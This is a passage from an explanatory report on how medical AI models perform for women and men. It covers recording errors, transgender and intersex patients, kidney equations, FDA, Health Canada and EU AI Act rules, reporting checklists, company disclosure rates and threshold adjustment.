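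The same error rate distorts the results more when the data include few patients of one sex, as in the veterans' kidney data. If 60 of 1,000 sick patients are women, a 2% error rate means that about 19 men and 59 women are recorded as women. Almost a quarter of the patients recorded as women are then men, so the measured sensitivity for women rises to about 82.4% and the gap falls to 7.6 points.

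Evaluators can look for errors by searching for diagnoses that don't fit the recorded sex, as Cai, DeBerardinis and colleagues did in *Navigating electronic health record accuracy by examination of sex incongruent conditions* (2024). They shouldn't automatically delete the mismatches, because a diagnosis of prostate cancer in a patient listed as female may be a typing error or may accurately describe a transgender woman.

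### Transgender and intersex patients

Separate figures for women and men provide almost no information about transgender patients. Suppose 1,000 sick patients are listed as women and 10 of them are transgender. If the model detects the disease in 80% of the other 990 but only 6 of those 10, the sensitivity for the whole group is 79.8%. A separate figure for the 10 patients would be very imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 31% to 83%. Publishing results for so few people might also make them identifiable.

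Even a large dataset may include too few transgender patients to evaluate a model on them separately. By the method in the previous section, an evaluator would need about 125 transgender patients with the disease to detect that a model's sensitivity is 80% for them and 90% for everyone else. If 1% of patients are transgender and 5% have the disease, finding those 125 would take about 250,000 patients. Albert and Delano report that even leading health systems may lack gender identity data for more than 75% of patients. If 75% lacked it, the evaluator would need about a million patients.

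Some researchers fill the gap by inferring who is transgender from diagnosis codes and hormone prescriptions. *When algorithms infer gender* warns that this method finds people whose care follows a predictable pattern, and that the codes often reflect what insurers will pay for. The method would mostly miss transgender people who have had no gender-related medical treatment, so a model's results for the people it identifies may not apply to other transgender people.

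Intersex patients have chromosomes, anatomy or other sex characteristics that don't fit the usual definition of male or female. Albert and Delano cite estimates that they make up 1.7% to 4% of the population, but the figure depends heavily on which conditions count. A two-option field lists all of these patients as female or male. A third option would still group together intersex people who differ in the traits that might affect a model.

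The changed-sex test that researchers use on language models is an easier check. If a model uses sex as an input, a doctor can change the recorded sex for a single patient and run the model again. If the result changes, the doctor knows the advice depends on a field that may not describe this patient. Laboratory results already have this problem. In *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records, a Qualitative Study*, a 22-year-old man complained that the laboratory judged his results by the female range, so they were "always a little bit off".

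### The case against relying on the two categories

Some critics object to the categories themselves, however carefully hospitals record them. Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, proposed sex contextualism in 2021, and several colleagues have since developed it. *Sex contextualism in laboratory research* (Pape, Miyagi and colleagues, 2024) argues that sex is a way of classifying people and doesn't cause anything by itself. On this view, health is affected by things that tend to go along with the category, such as hormone levels, organs or the way other people treat women, so researchers should work out which of these matters for their question and measure it.

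Their clearest example is cancer of the uterus. Researchers who divide the number of cases by the number of all women underestimate how common the disease is by 23% to 53%, because many women have had their uterus removed. If 25,000 of 100,000 women have no uterus and 30 of the other 75,000 develop the cancer in a year, the rate among those who could get it is 40 per 100,000, not 30.

The mistake would also make an AI model look better than it is. A uterine cancer model can easily classify women without a uterus correctly if their records mention a hysterectomy, so including them would lower its false positive rate without making it any better for the women who need it. An evaluator should test such a model on patients who have a uterus, whatever their recorded sex.

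Pape and colleagues also think the categories encourage doctors to replace one-size-fits-all medicine with "two sizes". For example, some campaigns tell people to look for different heart attack symptoms in women and men. But in one study of 34 characteristics of chest pain, 31 were about equally informative in both sexes, and the other three were not useful to doctors. Pape and colleagues add that merely splitting data into two groups leads people to see the groups as more different than they are.

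Leaders of the NIH have argued that medicine should replace race, a crude category, with direct measures of ancestry, environment and habits. In *Why "sex as a biological variable" conflicts with precision medicine initiatives*, DiMarco, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue that the same standard should apply to sex. They point out that early claims about men's biological vulnerability to Covid-19 drew attention away from differences among women and among men, although Black women were dying at higher rates than white men.

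Like the warning about sex essentialism in the first section, this objection is a stronger argument against assuming that biology explains a performance gap than against looking for a gap. Pape and colleagues write mostly about laboratory research, which aims to find causes. A hospital needs to know if its model is missing women's heart attacks, even if nobody yet knows whether hormones, body size or doctors' habits are responsible. The chest pain study, too, could find that women's and men's symptoms were similar only by comparing the two groups.

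### The case for keeping the comparison

Arnold, Klein and colleagues (2024) reply in *Male-female comparisons are powerful in biomedical research* that abandoning these comparisons would hold back a part of medicine that researchers have long neglected. Undark reported that a co-author, the neuroscientist Jeffrey Mogil, led a 2015 study in which male mice used immune cells called microglia to transmit pain signals and female mice did not. Researchers might never have found this difference if they had waited to learn which trait mattered before comparing the sexes.

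Evaluators of AI models often don't know in advance why a model will fail, and sex is one of the few fields that nearly every dataset contains. Hormone levels, muscle mass and organ size are usually missing. Unless an evaluator has guessed the right trait and found data on it, comparing results for women and men may be the only way to detect the failure.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. *Transcending the Male–Female Binary in Biomedical Research* concedes that male–female comparisons can offer "initial signals and general directions". Albert and Delano recommend checking a model's performance in subgroups, as long as nobody assumes the differences are innate. Ritz and DuBois (2025), in *Reframing the sex debate in scientific research*, suggest that male–female comparisons are most useful where researchers have paid little attention to sex, and that specific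 traits become more informative once a difference is well documented.

Most medical AI models belong in the first group, because few developers have published results by sex. It makes sense to start with the recorded sex, report where the entry came from, and measure more specific traits if the model's performance differs between women and men. Measuring those traits need not require new data on every patient. Albert and Delano suggest surveying a representative sample of patients, and using lists of the organs each patient has where hospitals keep them.

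### Kidney function: replacing sex with a measurement

Kidney tests are a good example of both the value of using sex and its limits. Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, which comes mostly from muscle. Women have less muscle on average, so the same creatinine level usually means that a woman's kidneys are working less well than a man's. A widely used 2021 equation, known as CKD-EPI, allows for this. For creatinine levels above 0.9 mg per decilitre, it estimates the filtration rate as

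142 × (0.9 / creatinine)^1.2 × 0.9938^age for men

142 × 1.012 × (0.7 / creatinine)^1.2 × 0.9938^age for women

A 60-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.1 mg/dL has an estimated kidney filtration rate of 77 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size) if recorded as a man, and 58 if recorded as a woman. A rate below 60 for at least three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so changing the recorded sex can change the diagnosis.

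The equation uses sex as an imprecise proxy for muscle mass. It is likely to underestimate the kidney function of a very muscular woman and overestimate that of a frail man. Neither the female nor the male version is certain to be accurate for a transgender man whose muscles have grown on testosterone.

Doctors can instead measure cystatin C, a protein that almost all cells make and that depends much less on muscle, so the estimate needs much less adjustment for sex. With creatinine, the equation gives the woman a rate 25% lower than a man of the same age with the same blood level. The standard cystatin C equation from 2012 lowers a woman's estimate by only about 7%, and a European equation published in 2023 doesn't use sex.

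A cystatin C test costs more than a creatinine test, and most old records don't include one. Smoking, inflammation and some medicines also affect cystatin C levels. An evaluator who has only creatinine should not just drop sex from the equation, because a single formula for everyone would tend to overestimate women's kidney function and underestimate men's.

Something like this seems to have happened with MELD, a score that helps decide who gets a liver transplant first. *Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* found that MELD performed worse for women. Older versions use creatinine but not sex, so they probably underestimated how ill some women were. In 2023 the US transplant system switched to a version that adds points for female patients. Comparing the score's results for women and men was a way to find out that leaving out sex had not made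 it fair.

### When should a model use sex as an input?

Unlike the kidney equation, many clinical tools use sex for reasons that are not well known. Davis, Danielsen and colleagues (2026), in *The extent of gender/sex variables included in clinical algorithms across medical specialties*, reviewed 602 calculators on MDCalc, a website that doctors use to work out risks and doses, and found that 112 (18.6%) used sex or gender. Some added points for being female or male, while others used sex to interpret another input, as the kidney equation does. Fewer than half came with any written justification for the choice when first developed, and only five had been updated since.

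Deb and colleagues reviewed the same website and counted 84 such tools out of 821, so the total evidently depends on how reviewers define a tool and an input. All but one of the 84 offered only "male" and "female". Of the 70 original studies that mentioned sex or gender, 55 took it from health records and 13 asked the patients. So a doctor who enters a patient's sex often can't know whether the entry means the same thing as it did in the study behind the tool.

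Most of these calculators are simple formulas, but developers of AI models face the same choice. They could build the model with and without sex as an input and compare calibration and ranking in each group. If sex improves the predictions, they could then add the trait it might stand for, such as body weight or organ size, and see whether sex still helps. If it doesn't, they can leave sex out and spare transgender and intersex patients an input that may not fit them.

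Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025), in *Sex in the medical machine*, are wary of going further and building separate "pink" and "blue" models. They examine three examples from Alzheimer's research and argue that people will read sex in such models as a biological cause, even if the developers intended only to predict, and will then overlook social differences between women and men. This risk is worth taking seriously, but it has to be weighed against how much the separate models improve predictions, which can only be measured by testing them on both sexes.

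### Gender data in the United States and Canada

Checking how well models work for transgender patients will probably become harder in the US. Federal policy had been moving towards collecting more data. Albert and Delano report that from 2018, record systems had to be able to store gender identity to be certified for some medical uses, and that in 2021 the health department announced it would add gender identity to a national data standard. In January 2025, Executive Order 14168 reversed that trend by instructing federal agencies not to ask for gender identity on their forms. The government has also ended grants it had already approved for research on sex and gender, according to Ritz and DuBois.

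The order is addressed to federal agencies, so a private hospital can still ask its patients about gender. Evaluators can still compare women with men. But they will probably have fewer national datasets for finding problems that affect transgender people, who were already hard to study because of their small numbers.

Canada's research funding rules still cover gender as well as sex, and so does its guidance on AI medical devices. Angela Kaida, who directs the gender institute at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, told Undark that gender affects how people get care and whether others believe their symptoms. If a model misses sick women because doctors dismissed their complaints, evaluators will not find the reason by measuring hormones or organs.

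Hospitals may not have both kinds of data in usable form. *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records* (Lau, Antonio and colleagues, 2020) found that Canadian systems used inconsistent names and codes for sex and gender. An evaluator who combines records from several Canadian hospitals would have to ask each one what its sex and gender fields mean.

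## What do regulators and journals already ask of medical AI, and what do developers publish?

A company usually has to apply to the FDA before it can sell diagnostic AI software in the US, and the agency already encourages applicants to report performance by sex. Its main advice on this is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance for makers of medical devices that contain an AI model. The FDA issued it on 7 January 2025, the same day it announced its draft on sex differences in clinical trials.

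### What the FDA recommends

The FDA mainly argues that an average over all patients can hide poor performance in one group. The device may be unsafe for that group, which could limit which patients the company can market it for. The FDA considers AI devices particularly prone to unexpected differences between groups because models learn patterns from large datasets and users can't easily see which patterns a model uses. As an example, it describes the kind of shortcut suspected in some chest X-ray models, where the model treats signs of a patient's group as signs of disease.

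The agency therefore recommends that companies address sex throughout the application. They should describe the sex and other characteristics of the patients in both the training and test data, and explain how those patients represent the people on whom doctors will use the device. Before the main test, they should write a plan for analysing subgroups, generally including patient sex. They should then give the results by subgroup to the FDA and explain them in the labelling, which includes the device's instructions. Every performance estimate in the labelling should have a confidence interval.

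The labelling should also describe performance at each operating point (a decision threshold at which the device can run), with subgroup results for each where applicable. Some devices let a hospital choose between a setting that flags many patients and one that flags few, and results by sex at one setting may not hold at the other.

The invented hospital model from the first section illustrates why. Its scores run somewhat higher for men than for comparable women. The middle row of this table is the threshold the hospital used, and the other two follow from the same bell curves:

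| Setting | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | False positive rate, women | False positive rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 53% | 66% | 2% | 4% |
| Original | 80% | 88% | 10% | 17% |
| Cautious | 95% | 97% | 30% | 42% |

The main problem at the strict setting is that the model misses almost half of the cases in women. At the cautious setting, it finds nearly all the sick patients of both sexes, and the main difference is that it raises more false alarms in men. If a company published results by sex only for the cautious setting, a hospital using the strict one would not be warned about the missed cases in women.

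Like the NIH, the FDA asks for an estimate in each sex but doesn't insist on a precise one, and it doesn't expect every test to be large enough to detect a gap between women and men. If a company claims that its device performs well in a particular subgroup, it needs enough patients in that subgroup to support the claim statistically. Otherwise it should try to include "reasonable numbers" from each subgroup so that the results are meaningful, but the FDA doesn't define a reasonable number.

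The FDA also recognises that old datasets may lack demographic data about patients. A company without these data should explain why they are missing, why the test is still adequate, and how it has controlled the risks of not analysing subgroups. This exception is sensible for a rare disease with only one usable dataset. But a company could choose a dataset that doesn't record patients' sex when a better one exists, so the exception's effect depends on how hard FDA reviewers question the explanation.

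The agency also warns that a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex" when one records sex at birth and the other records what the patient reported. The installation instructions may therefore need to define the term. Otherwise, a model that takes sex as an input could receive a different kind of information in the hospital than it did in testing.

Many imaging devices advise a radiologist, who makes the decision. For these, the FDA usually relies on a reader study, which compares how well doctors perform with and without the device. Results by sex from a reader study describe the doctor and the software working together. If doctors catch most of the cases that the model misses in women, the gap between women and men in the model's own sensitivity could be much larger than the gap in the reader study. It could also be smaller, if doctors trust the model's negative results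 more when the patient is a woman. For a hospital to tell which has happened, companies would need to publish results by sex for both the model alone and the reader study.

For details on analysing sex, the FDA refers companies to its 2014 guidance, *Evaluation of Sex-Specific Data in Medical Device Clinical Studies*, which covers medical devices in general. The agency recommends that companies enrol women and men in proportions that reflect who has the condition, look for differences between the sexes, and report the results for each. The recruitment advice is of limited use to a company that tests its model on stored X-rays, but the company can still follow the advice on analysis and reporting.

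### How much weight the FDA's advice carries

Both documents are guidance, so neither binds companies. The AI guidance also appears to still be a draft as of December 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the "B-list", which the agency works through as resources permit. That fiscal year ended in September. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is a separate document, which is final but covers how companies can plan updates to a model in advance.

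Companies still have reasons to follow the draft. The law requires a device's labelling to contain adequate directions for safe use, and the FDA suggests that clear information about a model's performance is one way to meet that requirement. A reviewer who doubts that a device is safe and effective for women can also ask for more evidence before the agency lets the company sell it. But different reviewers may ask for different things, and outsiders can't easily check what they asked for.

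### Health Canada

Canada's regulator has a broader approach, called Sex and Gender-Based Analysis Plus (SGBA Plus). Health Canada's *Guidance on clinical evidence requirements for medical devices* defines it as a way to assess how a product may affect diverse groups of people. It covers biological factors related to sex, social factors related to gender, and race, ethnicity and other aspects of identity.

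Health Canada first proposed applying this analysis to AI devices in a 2023 draft, *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. It asked manufacturers to use SGBA Plus throughout a device's life, from design to monitoring after sale. This included "collecting and analyzing disaggregated data on sub-populations" in clinical studies, training data and test data, "as appropriate". The data were also to reflect the device's intended patients, and Health Canada listed biological differences between the sexes as one thing to consider. A manufacturer without some of this information could offer a justification or an alternative.

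Health Canada published the final guidance in February 2025, and its *Guidance documents on medical devices* now lists a version dated 1 April 2026. According to RegDesk's *Health Canada Pre-market Guidance for ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by a company that sells compliance software, the 2025 version kept SGBA Plus and asked manufacturers for subgroup analyses both when they test the model and when they clinically validate the device.

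SGBA Plus could lead a manufacturer to notice problems that a comparison of recorded results would miss, such as symptoms that doctors dismissed in women and never wrote down. But Health Canada's 2023 wording was vaguer than the FDA's about what to report. Health Canada did not specifically ask for sensitivity in women at each threshold, and a manufacturer could read "as appropriate" to mean that separate figures are unnecessary.

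Health Canada's guidance does not have the force of law either, according to NSF's *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published (March/April 2026)* (2026). However, the regulator can attach enforceable conditions to a device's licence. Since 1 January 2026, Canada's health minister has been able to add or change these conditions at any time after a device goes on sale. One typical condition is collecting data on under-represented patients. The minister could therefore license a model tested on few women and require the manufacturer to gather more evidence about them, which would be stronger than asking for a comparison that a small test set can't support.

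### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further and written duties about patient groups into law, though they do not yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act of 2024 treats an AI medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Most software that helps diagnose or treat patients falls into this category.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to train and test them on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the systems will be used on. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

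Of the Act's rules, those on documentation come closest to requiring results by sex. The technical file must describe the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. The instructions must describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Neither rule requires separate figures for women and men, so a developer could report by age or type of disease instead. But if hospitals will use a model on both sexes, its developer would struggle to argue that sex is irrelevant without having checked.

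As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, and in December 2025 it proposed changing device law so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. With or without the delay, a company selling an AI device in December 2026 does not yet have to comply with the high-risk duties, but it must follow the EU's existing device law, which requires evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended for its target patients.

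### Rules for US hospitals and record systems

The FDA regulates the companies that make devices, while a 2024 US regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, covers their use in health care. Health care providers and insurers that receive federal funding must not discriminate by sex, race, age or certain other characteristics through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts and simple scores as well as AI models.

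Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use such a characteristic as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. This would lead a hospital to examine the kidney equation and many of the 112 calculators that Davis and colleagues found to use sex or gender. The rule does not ban such inputs.

A hospital can comply with the duty to identify tools without measuring how well any of them perform in women. The duty also depends on a tool's inputs, and a tool can work badly for women without using sex as an input. A hospital searching for tools that use sex would have missed the older versions of MELD, the liver transplant score that performed worse for women. It could also miss a chest X-ray model, which may detect a patient's sex from the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies in such cases, but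 somebody has to notice the problem first, and the obvious way to do that is to compare results for women and men.

From the start of 2025, a US health department rule also required developers of certified electronic record software to give users information about the predictive models they supplied. This included whether a model used sex or other demographic traits as inputs, how representative the training data were, and what the developers knew about the model's validity and fairness. The information goes to the software's users, not to the public, and it doesn't cover every model a hospital might buy from someone else.

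In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, often called "model cards", as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. Without them, a hospital would have to negotiate with its supplier for the same information. A large hospital group may be able to do that, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

### What journals ask of authors

Researchers who publish a study of a medical AI model face different expectations, set out in checklists that journals can adopt. The appropriate checklist depends on the kind of study.

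TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models, is the most explicit about subgroups. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report performance, with confidence intervals, for any key subgroups, such as sociodemographic groups, and to describe what they did to address fairness. The checklist does not require sex to be one of the subgroups, so researchers can report results only by age or hospital and still satisfy the item.

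STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of how accurately an AI test diagnoses a condition. It extends an older checklist for diagnostic tests with items on datasets and on algorithmic bias and fairness. Following it should give readers a better idea of who was tested, but it too has no fixed requirement to report sensitivity and specificity separately for women and men.

CONSORT-AI, from 2020, is a reporting checklist for randomised trials of AI tools. It builds on the general CONSORT checklist, under which authors should report any subgroup analyses they did and say which they had planned. Under CONSORT-AI, they should also describe any analysis of the model's errors. Neither item requires investigators to analyse results by sex. The checklist also applies to few devices at present, since Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only three of 1,357 that had been tested on patient outcomes.

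The SAGER guidelines fill some of this gap because they recommend reporting data by sex in any field. But all of these documents apply only to studies submitted to a journal, and a company can get permission to sell a device in the US without publishing a paper about it.

### Which AI studies the NIH policy covers

For research it funds, the NIH already has a policy on comparing women and men, but whether a study of an AI model falls under it depends on how the researchers test the model. Suppose the NIH pays a university team to develop a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and to evaluate it in three steps:

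| Study | Must it include women? | Must it compare women and men? |
|---|---|---|
| The team tests the model on stored records that don't identify the patients | No | No |
| The team tries the alerts on 60 patients in one ward | Yes | No |
| The team randomly assigns 3,000 patients to AI alerts or ordinary care | Yes | Yes, by a valid analysis |

The last study, a large trial, counts as a Phase 3 trial under the NIH's definition. The pilot study on one ward is clinical research but is too small to meet that definition. If the FDA regulates the software as a device, the team would generally have to post the large trial's results by sex on ClinicalTrials.gov.

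The NIH inclusion policy usually doesn't apply to tests of AI models on stored records. Federal rules on research ethics exempt many studies that reuse existing records, including those in which the researchers record nothing that would identify a patient. The NIH doesn't count studies that qualify for this exemption, known as Exemption 4, as clinical research under the policy. For studies of existing data that don't qualify, researchers must report the sex of the people in the dataset as far as they know it, but they don't have to recruit anyone else or compare the model's performance in women and men.

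The NIH's strictest requirement therefore applies to the rarest kind of AI study. The team in the example may have 100,000 stored records, half of them from women, and could compare the model's performance by sex in an afternoon. But it is required to do so only in the trial of 3,000 patients, where far fewer women will develop sepsis than in the records and the comparison will be much less precise.

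The SABV policy seems to cover more of these studies because it isn't limited to Phase 3 trials. A reviewer could mark down the sepsis team's application if it ignored sex, though the Northwestern University study suggests that such reviews often don't lead to published results by sex. Neither policy applies to a company that develops a model with its own money.

### What companies publish

Surveys of devices on the US market show that few companies publish results by sex. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker, Baj and colleagues reviewed 903 AI devices on the FDA's list and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Only 145 devices had sex-specific data, which is 28.7% of those with a study and 16% of all the devices reviewed. The studies for 117 devices addressed age groups.

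*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published the same year, examined 691 devices and found worse reporting. Only 4.5% of the devices' public summaries, or about 31, gave any demographic information about the patients. The median test sample was 300.

Both studies used the FDA's list, so many of the devices were the same, but the percentages differ widely. This is partly because the 28.7% excludes devices without a clinical study. Even the 16% is more than three times the 4.5%, though, so the two teams must have counted different things or searched different documents. "Sex-specific data" could also mean either sensitivity in women or only the number of women in the test, so the 28.7% is best read as an upper limit on the share of those 505 devices with published performance by sex.

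In a 2026 Japanese review, Walston and colleagues looked more directly for subgroup results for commercially available products and found no results by sex for any of them.

The lack of basic demographics matters almost as much as the lack of results by sex. Without demographics, a reader can't tell whether the test included any women. The reader also can't use the formula from Walston and colleagues to find the lowest sensitivity the device could have in women, because it requires the women's share of the sick patients.

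Publishing separate figures would not settle the question for most devices, because their test samples are too small. Suppose a test of 300 patients includes equal numbers of women and men, and a third of each have the disease. Only 50 of the women would then have it, about a quarter of the number needed to reliably detect a gap between 80% sensitivity in one sex and 90% in the other. To rule out a gap that large, the FDA's "reasonable numbers" would have to be well above what half of these companies tested.

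### What the FDA sees and what the public sees

These surveys measure what companies disclose, which may be less than what they know or have told the regulator. A company's application to the FDA can run to thousands of pages, most of them confidential, and the public usually sees a summary of a few pages. For the most common type of application, the 510(k), the company normally writes the summary itself, but it can instead promise to provide safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks.

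A summary may contain no results by sex because the company never split the results or because its test data didn't record sex. The company may also have done the analysis and sent it to the FDA without including it in the summary. Or the results may be in the labelling, which hospitals that buy the device receive but researchers who survey public summaries may not. The 4.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often companies test their models by sex, but it does show that a patient, or a doctor deciding whether to ask for the device, usually can't find out whether a model was tested this way.

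The FDA's draft AI guidance could narrow the difference between what the agency knows and what it makes public. The draft's section on public summaries includes an example of a 510(k) summary with a model card, a short structured description of the model and the evidence for it. A company could use the card to report the numbers of women and men and the model's performance in each group. But the FDA does not require model cards, so a company that found a performance gap between women and men could leave the card out.

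European and Canadian rules also direct much of the information to regulators and buyers. Under the EU AI Act, the technical file, which includes accuracy for specific groups, goes to the authorities and the body that assesses the device, and the instructions go to users. The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device need not be listed. In Canada, manufacturers submit their evidence with the licence application. In its 2023 draft, Health Canada described SGBA Plus as part of how manufacturers manage risk but did not ask them to publish the analysis.

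Before buying a device, a hospital can ask the company for the subgroup results in its FDA application and make the purchase depend on the answer. Independent researchers have a harder time getting these results. Under US freedom of information law, anyone can request a 510(k) file after the FDA has cleared the device, but the agency removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before releasing it, and the request can take months.

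## Which reasons for the trial rules carry over to AI models, and which do not?

Regulators mostly encourage companies to report a medical AI model's results by sex but do not require it, and few companies publish such results. Whether regulators should require it depends partly on how well the reasons for the trial rules apply to software.

### Who wants a requirement, and who objects?

In February 2026 the Society for Women's Health Research (2026) urged the US health department to treat sex as a biological variable in its regulation of clinical AI. The society argued that models trained mainly on men's data may miss more disease in women, but it didn't specify what developers should publish. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, went further and argued that collecting data by sex "must become routine, not optional". Shannon Walston, who led the Japanese review that found no results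 by sex for commercial products, called on everyone from researchers to regulators to encourage thorough reporting, according to Osaka Metropolitan University (2026).

Device makers object more to the breadth of the FDA's draft AI guidance than to reporting results by sex. In *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, Eglovitch (2025) reports that the trade association AdvaMed warned of "excessive burdens" on makers of simpler, lower-risk products. The American Medical Association welcomed the draft because doctors would learn more about how companies had tested their devices.

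DiMarco and colleagues, writing about biomedical research in general, argued that policies requiring a male–female comparison everywhere produce lists of differences with little relevance to anyone's health.

The US government has moved away from compulsory disclosure. Developers of certified health record software must supply model cards with 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists performance and fairness testing among them, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) likened the information to a nutrition label. On 26 October 2026 the health department finalised its proposal to drop the requirement, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect around the end of December.

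ONC, the department's office for health record technology, gave a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as one reason for proposing to remove the requirement, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But the requirement had applied for less than a year by then, so hospitals had had little time to show that the information was useful.

### Reasons that carry over

The argument that averages hide harm applies at least as well to models as to drugs. Most treatments that researchers have compared seem to work about equally well in women and men, so the average result of a drug trial is often a fair guide for both. But most of the chest X-ray models tested in Boston had significantly different false positive rates in women and men when both sexes shared a threshold. Those gaps may be small, but a hospital can't assume that a model's average performance describes either sex.

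Cost is less of an obstacle to comparing women and men when testing a model than when testing a drug. A precise comparison in a drug trial requires recruiting and treating thousands of extra people, whereas an evaluator with labelled records only needs to know each patient's sex. Finding enough women with the disease and checking their diagnoses may still be expensive.

A third argument is that one model may serve millions of people. If hospitals use a model on a million women a year and a tenth of them have the disease, each percentage point of sensitivity lost means 1,000 more missed cases a year. Widely used drugs also reach millions of people, so scale doesn't set AI apart. But wider use does make reporting more likely to be worth the cost, because a test costs the same whether one hospital or a thousand use the model.

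A gap between women and men can also be easier to fix in a model than in a drug. If a model's scores run lower in women, a hospital can often change the threshold without retraining the model. The maker of a drug that works less well in women can sometimes change the dose, but may have nothing better to offer them.

One reason for the trial rules is that women should decide for themselves whether to take part. That reason barely applies to AI models, because testing a model on stored records doesn't take that choice away from women or expose them to an experimental drug. The case for reporting a model's results by sex therefore depends on how useful the results are to future patients.

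### Repairing a gap at the threshold

In the first section's invented example, which had 100 sick patients of each sex, the model missed more of the women's cases and raised more false alarms in men. The hospital could make the error rates equal by raising the men's threshold, lowering the women's, or moving both:

| Thresholds | Missed cases, women | Missed cases, men | False alarms, women | False alarms, men |
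|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 20 | 12 | 90 | 153 |
| Men's raised | 20 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Women's lowered | 12 | 12 | 153 | 153 |
| Both moved | 16 | 16 | about 117 | about 117 |

Raising the men's threshold gives both sexes a sensitivity of about 80% and a false positive rate of about 10%. The model then misses 20 sick men instead of 12, and no woman is better off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this kind of change "levelling down". Their example is an imaginary lung cancer model that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more of the borderline Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once the false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still close any remaining gap by telling some borderline white patients that their risk is low.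 More white patients will then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient benefits.

Developers can make results worse for the better-off group without intending to. Many methods for making models fairer look for the most accurate model that has equal rates in both groups. Changing the model's least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, so these methods change predictions for borderline cases in both groups, helping one group and harming the other. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data, the gaps narrowed partly because results got worse for the better-off group. The toolkits' usual reports showed only the difference between the groups, so a user would not have seen the decline.

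In the invented hospital, however, raising the men's threshold would also spare 63 healthy men a false alarm, so it isn't pure levelling down. The model would stop flagging 71 men, of whom 8 are sick, an average risk of 11%. If the disease is dangerous and the follow-up test is harmless, the hospital should keep flagging them. If the follow-up is a risky operation, it may be right to stop. Either way, the decision depends on what is good for those men, not on the women's results.

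The women's results show that the shared threshold treats equal risks differently. Under the bell curves in the example, it corresponds to a risk of about 15% in a woman but only 8% in a man. If an 11% risk justifies flagging a man, it also justifies flagging the 71 women with the same average risk whom the model does not flag now. The hospital should then lower the women's threshold. If it also raised the men's threshold so that both matched the same risk, midway between the current two, the model would miss four more cases in men and four fewer in women. The total would stay at 32 missed cases, with about 10 fewer false alarms than under the shared threshold.

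This works because the disease is equally common in both sexes and the model ranks women and men equally well. If the disease were rarer in women, using the same risk threshold for both sexes would generally leave their error rates unequal. If the model ranked women less well, changing the thresholds could make one error rate equal, but women would still get less accurate predictions and would need a better model. 360info gives the example of GRACE, a risk score for heart attack patients, which researchers updated in 2022 with AI models that account for differences in the disease between women and men.

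Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold first, but they did not test whether changing it would remove the gaps they found. One correction may not suit every hospital. The team ran the same 117 chest X-ray models at the same thresholds in Boston and at Stanford, and found significant gaps in false positive rates between women and men for many more models in Boston. They also cite research by Yang and colleagues showing that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data. A hospital should therefore test separate thresholds on its own patients before using them.

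### Objections to borrowing the trial rules

A randomised trial estimates what a treatment does, because chance decides who gets it. A performance gap between women and men is a weaker finding, because it depends on who the patients are. The model in the earlier example finds severe cases more easily than mild ones, and its sensitivity was 12 points lower in women only because a smaller share of the sick women than of the sick men had severe disease. The same model would have no gap at a hospital where severe disease was equally common in both groups.

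Pfohl and colleagues warn that separate figures for women and men may also be invalid if the data don't represent the patients, unless evaluators make explicit assumptions about how the bias arose. For example, if doctors order X-rays for women only when the symptoms are obvious, the women's cases in the archive will be unusually easy, and the model will seem more sensitive in women than it is.

These are good reasons to report where the patients came from and how ill they were, but weaker reasons to withhold separate figures for women and men, since doctors need to know how many of the women's cases their model misses. Pfohl and colleagues themselves want evaluators to keep the separate figures and add other analyses. But error rates can't show whether using the model improves women's health as much as men's. That is a question about cause and effect, which calls for a trial comparing care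 with and without the model.

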